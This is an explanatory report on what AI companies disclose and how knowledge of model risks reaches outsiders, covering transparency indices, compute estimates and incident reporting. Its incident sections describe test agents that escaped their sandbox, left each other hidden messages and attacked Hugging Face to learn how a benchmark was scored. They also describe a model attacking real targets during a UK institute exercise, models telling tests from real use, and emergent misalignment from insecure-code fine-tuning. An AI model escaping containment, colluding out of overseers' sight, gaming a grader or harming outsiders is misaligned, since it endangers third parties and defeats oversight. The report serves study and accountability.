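Confirming that a proof is correct doesn't settle who deserves credit for it either. OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness". But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

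The proof also doesn't record how much computing the search took, how many attempts failed, or how much people helped. OpenAI hasn't released the model that wrote the October papers, so outsiders can verify the theorems but can't reproduce the discovery. They have to rely on the company's account of what AI can do on its own and how much computing it needs.

Most AI research can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, because its claims are about what happened in an experiment. Lean could confirm that 30 harmful replies out of 1,000 is 3 percent, but not that the model gave those replies, that someone labelled them correctly, or that the 1,000 requests resemble what people ask in practice.

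Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a more modest check for experiments. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's saved outputs and the scoring program, and a reviewer would run that program. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short program and up to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a score, but not invented outputs.

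## What do AI companies leave unpublished?

The companies behind the most capable AI models release less about them than they once did. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion learned numbers), the mix of its training text and the amount of computing used to train it. Even then, it was vague about some sources, such as two book collections it called only Books1 and Books2. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 covered exam scores and safety tests but gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data or the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside advisers, who would help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

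### What companies withhold, and why

Companies have a legal reason not to disclose their training data. Copyright owners have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A developer that published a full list of its sources would give future plaintiffs evidence. Companies are unlikely to admit this motive publicly, so outsiders have to infer it from the incentives. Competition is another reason, because good data is expensive to collect and clean, and a rival could copy any methods a developer disclosed.

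Competition is probably the main reason AI companies withhold their training methods. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. In a *Science* article reprinted at length by the blog Roughly Daily, Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. The usual cautionary example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper and OpenAI used to build its GPT models. Google patented parts of the design, but "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that", said Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta.

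Failed experiments rarely get into print in any science. Writing them up takes time, and for a company a published dead end also saves competitors money. DeepSeek was an exception, because its January 2025 preprint described two approaches that hadn't worked. Without the failures, readers can't tell how much luck went into a success. If a company tries 20 useless training tricks, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one looks like a success is:

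1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The company could then publish an accurate account of that one experiment and still mislead its readers.

AI companies have a security reason to withhold some details. Publishing exactly how a company protects its weights from theft would show thieves which defenses they have to get past.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Companies also have reputations to protect. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers it considered strategic and had tightened its internal review. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) recounted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that researchers found it harder to publish work that might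 expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

Publication lag doesn't include the embargo, which comes before the preprint. If DeepMind holds a finished paper for six months and the NeurIPS calendar then adds seven, the peer-reviewed version appears 13 months after the researchers finished. A rival who posts the same idea in the meantime gets the earlier date.

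Researchers also alleged that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A wish to make Google look good would not alone explain withholding the work on OpenAI, but managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor.

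Outsiders can't easily check this allegation because they don't see the drafts that a company turns down. If the allegation is true, these rejections probably do more damage than the embargo, since an embargoed paper can still come out later. If DeepMind compared its Gemini model with a rival on ten tasks, and published only the five that Gemini won, every published result would be correct, but Gemini would appear never to lose.

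Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Researchers around the world use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. But the embargo reportedly applied to strategic papers on generative AI, and a paper about a biology tool might not have counted as one.

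The rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Zeki Data, which tracks where technical staff work, estimated that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. In the year to August 2026, a quarter of the people who left went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Neither company publishes much about how it builds its models, so most of them probably did not move there for the freedom to publish.

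### Startups without papers

Many AI startups, unlike DeepMind with its long record of publishing, have published nothing. On 16 July 2026 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv about AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They identified 317 that had existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or last author worked at one of them, treating first or last authorship as a sign that the company had contributed substantially.

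According to the *Science* article that Roughly Daily reprinted, the team found 2,077 such publications, 1,389 peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none, so fewer than 160 produced the full set. The top 5 percent of companies, about 16, received more than 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone nearly 40 percent. Even at OpenAI, which employs roughly 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more qualifying papers. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

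Ioannidis asked how anyone could judge whether these companies' claims were real and reproducible. In 2015 he was the first to publicly question why Theranos, a blood-testing startup whose data turned out to be fraudulent, had so few peer-reviewed studies.

But a company without papers isn't necessarily withholding research. Some unicorns probably sell products built on other companies' models and do little research of their own. The team also counted only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta, and it missed papers on which a startup's employees were only middle authors.

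It also didn't track work that companies released only through blog posts and their own technical reports. Startups move faster than peer review, and many prefer to announce a model on a blog and put the code or data online. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, calls this the "blogification" of research. He cares more about whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify its work than about where it announces that work. By that standard, a startup that has published no papers but offers a downloadable model can be easier to check than one with a peer-reviewed paper about a closed model.

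Abdalla thinks the low numbers reflect commercial incentives more than a failure to follow scientific norms. "It's not the company's job to advance science, right?" he told *Science*. Shareholders generally don't invest in a company to advance science, but a hospital or government agency that buys its product still has to decide whether to believe the company's claims about it.

### Scoring what companies disclose

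The Foundation Model Transparency Index directly measures what companies disclose about their foundation models, wherever they publish it. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can build on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025. Of its 100 one-point indicators, 34 cover what went into a company's flagship model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it.

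Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers assembled reports for the other six. They used AI agents to search for public information and manually reviewed everything the agents found.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
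| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95 points, the highest in any edition. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Neither company disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The average for all 13 companies was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some disclosures did stop. In 2024, but not in 2025, AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy it had used to train its model. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral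 37.

Companies revealed least about training data, computing, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much this overlap has raised the published scores.

Companies that released their model weights weren't necessarily open about anything else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba on open-weight models, and the three averaged only 30 points. A company's products and customers seem to matter more. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may ask where the data came from before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want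 to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

The total weights all disclosures equally. A company earns one point for revealing how much water it used in training and one point for revealing the overlap between its training data and its tests, although the overlap matters far more for interpreting the model's results.

### How far off outside estimates can be

When a company doesn't publish a figure, outsiders estimate it, and other people then rely on the estimate. One example is the amount of computing used to train a model, which governments use to decide which models to regulate. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's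 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added on X that many of the models had used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

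Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first version of its Claude Opus 4 models. A common rule of thumb shows how outsiders arrive at a number like that:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for each token, or chunk of text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion of them and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens in total:

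6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

After the disclosure, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov considered a model with 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one, although the assumed model is less than a third smaller. Because Nesov ties the amount of text to the model's size, any error in the size affects the estimate twice. The size was itself a guess, based partly on the profit margin Anthropic seemed to make from running the model.

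The new number could be wrong too. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions. So the earlier estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what was probably Mythos 5, could still be about right.

Outsiders who overestimate the computing needed to build a model also underestimate the efficiency of its developer's methods. If Anthropic needed a quarter of the computing they assumed, its methods were four times as efficient as they thought, and a competitor that learned those methods could build a similar model with that smaller amount.

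Kaplan also released Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before the later stages of training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same loss, 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. The improvement must have come largely from later training, and outsiders waited almost two years for the numbers that show it. The figures also revealed a model from November 2026 that Anthropic was using internally but hadn't released. It scored 186.3 on the index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

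Kaplan acknowledged that companies rarely share this kind of data. The disclosure responded to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's loss figures in November and proposed that companies use loss to set limits on development. Kaplan used Anthropic's numbers to argue that loss alone would be a poor basis for such limits. In September Anthropic had already published a breakdown of its research computing for one week in July, in which safety work used about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Companies sometimes reveal closely held numbers, but they choose which ones and when.

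Lawmakers who relied on the public estimates might have expected a 10²⁶-operation threshold to catch models that in fact fall below it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The disclosure therefore also supports the company's own position. BackslashN worried that proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters would miss smaller clusters that might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, and estimated that a model at the level of Fable 5 might take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods.

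## How does knowledge about risks get out of the companies?

AI companies are usually the first to learn that one of their models has behaved dangerously, because they train the model, run most of the tests and keep the records. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that companies have and outside researchers mostly lack, including logs of how people use the models, safety incident reports, the data behind a model's later training, and internal test results. Outsiders depend on a few channels for this information.

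| Channel | Speed | Who controls the content | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Usually at launch | The developer | Models the company never releases |
| Company research blogs | Days to months | The developer | Raw data and results the company prefers to keep private |
| Outside evaluators | Weeks | The evaluator, on terms the company accepts | Anything outside the agreed scope |
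| Government institutes | A week to several months | The institute, though it may need the company's cooperation | Models and records the institute hasn't received |
| Researchers' forums | Hours to days | Anyone who posts | Company records |
| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | An employee, often with a journalist | Documents that others can check |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Months to years | Authors, referees and editors | Current models and private data |

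Developers can be frank about risks in their own documents. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. The model's system card ran to 244 pages, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaves most as intended, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic described involved earlier, internal versions. Anthropic disclosed those incidents after it had a better version to announce.

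The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results on the same model's hacking ability in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Readers could check one important part of Anthropic's account against these results, but AISI needed access to a model that the public couldn't use.

Researchers can respond within days on forums and blogs, as they did to Apple's paper on reasoning models, but they can only use what a company has released. Employees can reveal more. The public learned of Google DeepMind's publication embargo because current and former staff spoke to the Financial Times, though readers couldn't see the rules themselves.

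### Why safety research often skips the journals

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The search included company websites as well as arXiv, but the paper warns that it would miss unpublished work and anything a company shared in a form other than a paper.

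A company might not publish for several reasons besides the usual commercial secrecy. A method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, so a competitor would gain from reading about it. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it. Sometimes staff don't want to write a paper.

None of the 80 papers dealt mainly with risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to study these risks. Two years later, OpenAI's most serious known incident centred on this kind of interaction. OpenAI may have done relevant work that it never published, but outsiders couldn't build on it.

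Even published safety work can be hard to find. Strauss and colleagues studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Their main source was OpenAlex, a large research database that leaves out papers companies publish only on their own websites. It contained no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work separately. They didn't count system cards.

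Other researchers still read this work. In the same study, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. A company with this much attention gains little from a journal's approval. Journals can also be too slow, since people need to know about a model's dangers while they are using it, and the median journal article in Gabashvili's sample tested a model more than 16 months old. But a government adviser who reads only peer-reviewed papers will miss much of the research that specialists rely on.

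### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models were running as agents on tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

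OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most of the events. The last column counts from 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What happened or became public | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | −60 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
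| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | 16 |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds details about the models and other affected services | 17 |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' message board at a security conference | 25 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports | 46 |

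OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents and one more day to make its first public statement. Most of this first delay was therefore a failure of monitoring, and a rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day of discovery would hardly have shortened it. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack sooner and gave the first warning.

People inside OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. That information didn't spread far enough inside the company, let alone outside it, and the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

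Hugging Face's users didn't know until 16 July that they should replace their access credentials as a precaution. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company recognised that an AI system had carried out the attack but didn't know which model. For the next five days, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was a criminal or an accident at an AI company, which call for quite different precautions.

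In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and wrote that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the benchmark and had broken in to obtain the answers. The statement didn't mention the agents' message board. Three days later, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline (Fortune, 2026). According to Andrey, who runs the newsletter Last Week in AI, OpenAI staff described the message board at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and dated its origins to 7 May, five days before the date in OpenAI's later written account.

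For 15 days after OpenAI's first statement, other organisations could read that its models had escaped their test environment, but not how agents had shared what they found. The missing detail mattered to anyone running many agents at once. The UK institute's incident happened during those 15 days, and one of its agents also left messages for others to find. OpenAI may have shared more with other testers in private. An earlier public account might not have prevented the institute's incident, but it would at least have given the institute something specific to look for.

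### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

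Their account of the motive differed from OpenAI's first one. Many agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but mistakenly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so hiding the answers better would not have stopped them.

The investigators originally planned to stay for two days, until 31 July. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later received 1,196 from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. If they had published after the first visit, their report could have appeared almost four weeks sooner, but it would have contained that misunderstanding.

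OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information except a general description of the agreement's terms. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. But the agreement excluded some of what an outsider would most want to know when deciding whether to trust OpenAI: the earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards or response were adequate.

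The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous transcripts, although some of the attacking agents had used the same model. METR warned that its analysis agents made mistakes and that people could check only part of their work. It also acknowledged that it had made some editing decisions partly out of concern that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

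Other agreements can be broader. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who could discuss confidential information. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without such access, an investigator can describe an incident in detail but still not know how often the model would repeat it.

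### The UK institute's test

AISI's incident occurred during a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute counted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm.

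The conduct took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July. AISI's first report followed on 4 August, ten days after the conduct began and seven days after its discovery. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the report's date. A fuller analysis, which AISI lists as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, came out on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, in October, at least 65 days after the discovery.

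In August AISI couldn't say how likely the behaviour was in other settings, or how far the model had believed that it was in a fictional test. In October it reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often recognised, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. For the 80 days between the two reports, outsiders had no public evidence that this precaution would fail, so a company using Mythos 5 might reasonably have thought that it only needed to tell the model when a target was real.

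Anthropic described the conduct in October as "a severe form of dishonesty". That is a damaging judgment for a company to publish about its own model, so the assessment can't have been mere promotion. But outsiders still had to trust the model's developer and the institute whose test had gone wrong. AISI recognised this problem in its first report and planned a review by METR.

AISI was able to publish its first report within seven days because it didn't wait until it could explain what had happened. Its August report identified the unsafe test conditions, which other testers could change at once, and left the explanation of the model's reasoning for later. A journal would normally expect both in the same paper.

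### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments often have to respond while such investigations are still going on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They attribute the problem partly to developers knowing more about their models than governments and independent researchers do, and having commercial reasons to keep some of that information private.

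The result is what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in a measure that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better testing before launch would help, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

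The response to OpenAI's incident shows how hard it is to choose a safety measure before the details of an incident are known. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Andrey, it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Later disclosures showed that OpenAI's more immediate problem was noticing what its agents were doing. Its alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and it then began stopping the test runs. A shutdown requirement wouldn't have made the alarm go off sooner, though it could still be useful in another incident.

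Fifteen state attorneys general took a different early step on 3 August by instructing OpenAI to preserve all material from the incident. This made sense whether or not they knew the cause. Preserving records takes little effort compared with changing how a company builds models, and it can provide better evidence later. The dilemma is therefore less severe for measures that are easy to carry out, reversible or useful under several explanations.

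Bengio's team has tried to reduce the delay in its own work. Its first two full reports came out 13 months apart, in January 2025 and February 2026. Between them, the team published two shorter "Key Updates", one in October 2025 on new capabilities and one in November on safeguards. Evidence that appeared just after the first report could therefore reach policymakers in about nine months instead of 13.

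Even a recent summary goes out of date quickly. According to the February 2026 report, agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By June, METR (2026) was describing agents that could complete certain tasks that would take people weeks. The two measures aren't equivalent, but someone who had read only the February report would have had an outdated picture by summer. More frequent updates help, but their writers can't summarise incidents that companies haven't noticed or disclosed.

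### Stronger evidence for bigger claims

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (July 2026) proposes what people should accept as evidence, arguing that ordinary AI research and safety research have to establish different things. A researcher can demonstrate an ability by showing a model succeed, but to support a claim of safety, they have to show that serious failures won't occur, including rare ones and ones that an attacker or the model itself tries to conceal.

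This takes far more testing. Suppose a company claims that its agents leave their test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, it needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure to support the claim with 95 percent confidence, because a model that failed once in 1,000 runs would get through them all only about 5 percent of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

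For a limit of one in a million, the company would need about three million runs. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose model safe, since people can use it in endless ways, and proposes that the evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. A claim that a chatbot rarely gives rude answers would need much less support than a claim that an agent can safely run a company's computers.

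Navaie turns this into a code with eight principles, including independent verification. A four-level disclosure ladder lets researchers account for commercial secrets and details that could help attackers. It rests on the idea that someone can check evidence even if the public can't see it. The OpenAI investigation worked similarly. The public could read a report with up to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's team could read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts.

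As evidence that the field needs such a code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers are a small sample. The usual 95 percent interval for zero cases out of ten has this upper limit:

1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.28

Up to about 28 percent of such papers might have independent support. The measure also counts only checks that a paper cites, so it misses replications done after publication. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. The pilot suggests that researchers rarely obtain outside checks before they publish, but it can't show how many claims eventually receive one.

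Independent checking is expensive. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to study mainly one week of one incident. A university group couldn't afford that for an ordinary paper, and if every safety claim needed it, soon only the companies could make such claims. Navaie's code has tiers, so not every claim has to meet the strictest demands. The main difficulty is deciding which tier a claim belongs in, because its author has an incentive to make the stakes sound low.

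The ladder can give a company a safe way to share sensitive records, but the company may still refuse or choose which records to share. METR learned a lot from private access but still had to leave important questions unaddressed. When a company keeps evidence from every outside reviewer, people should treat its safety claim as unverified, even if it has good reasons for secrecy.

Delay is a serious objection to the code if it applies to both warnings and assurances. OpenAI published its first statement 36 days before METR's report. If it had waited for the independent findings, other companies would not have known during that time that its agents had broken out of a test. The statement was worth publishing even though it was incomplete and partly wrong about the motive. An equally incomplete statement that the agents were safe would have been much more dangerous to rely on. The strict standard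 therefore makes most sense for decisions such as releasing a model, while companies should publish warnings early and clearly mark the gaps.

Navaie also tested whether raters could apply the code's scoring scheme consistently to eight existing papers. Agreement was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores are right more often, or that researchers would accept the slower work while their competitors ignored the code.

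### Models the public never sees

A system card usually accompanies a product, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. In April 2026, three months before the attack, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al.) proposed regular disclosures about models that companies use for their own sensitive work, including AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's computer systems. Some laws and codes already require reports on internal use, but the paper found them vague about what the reports must contain.

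Their list covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A company would give scores on tests of AI research skills and explain how its internal models differ from its public ones. It would state how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. It would describe its safeguards and how it has tried to defeat them. It would also state which uses it forbids, who has access, and how staff can report incidents.

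Charnock and colleagues recognise that such details could reveal business plans or help someone get around a safeguard. A report that a company was shifting much of its computing to internal AI research might also push rivals to do the same. The researchers suggest giving the public general summaries and sharing the sensitive parts with auditors and regulators in confidence. Outside access has already helped in some cases. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

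The question about safeguards would have been especially relevant at OpenAI. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the protections on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to the internal tests. If the company had been required to describe this difference beforehand, an auditor could have asked why its most capable model had the weaker monitoring.

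But the proposal might not have covered this model. Charnock and colleagues define an internal deployment by the sensitive work a model does for the company, and an agent only taking a test isn't necessarily doing such work. The schedule could also be too slow. Under the proposal, companies would report test scores after every major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a 90-day period had begun with the agents' first message on 12 May, the report would have been due on 10 August, 30 days after the break-in. To catch a similar case in time, the rules would have to cover models still in training or testing, and companies would have to report serious warning signs as they appeared.

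## What does open release let outsiders learn and do?

Under reporting rules, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to measure and describe. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, examine its internals and train it further without asking permission. The table compares open weights with API access and with a fully open model such as Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

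| What outsiders want to study | Through an API | With the weights | With a fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes, with the developer's filters in place | Yes, with or without filters | Yes, with or without filters |
| Internal activity | No | Yes | Yes, including at earlier stages of training |
| Effects of further training | Only if the developer sells this as a service | Yes | Yes, starting from any saved stage |
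| Effects of the original training data | No | Only by guessing, with other text as a substitute | Yes, by searching the data or by changing them and retraining |
| Exact repetition later | Until the developer changes or retires the model | Yes, for tests of the finished model | Yes, and in principle for the training as well |

Some of the UK AI Security Institute's safety research depends on access to weights, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

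A fully open release includes much more than a model's weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the roughly six trillion tokens of text used in the model's main training stage, the programs and logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used checkpoints from Olmo and two other model families to study the order in which models acquire skills, which researchers can't determine from a finished model's weights alone.

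### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much each kind of access matters. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow bad task starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in a preprint in February 2025. The *Nature* article that followed, *Training large language models on narrow tasks* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes the original experiment and adds new ones.

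The researchers took 6,000 requests for help with programming and paired each with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. On eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

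Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind it matters.

The 20 percent figure depends heavily on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team chose the eight questions because they had already produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

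The researchers could make this discovery without GPT-4o's weights because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its closed models. OpenAI also gave them free computing credits. The later steps required more access.

| Made public | Finding | Access used |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Training on insecure code makes GPT-4o misbehave broadly | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| June 2025 | Bad advice has the same effect, even in models with half a billion parameters | Weights |
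| June 2025 | A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o helps to cause the misbehaviour | OpenAI's internal access |
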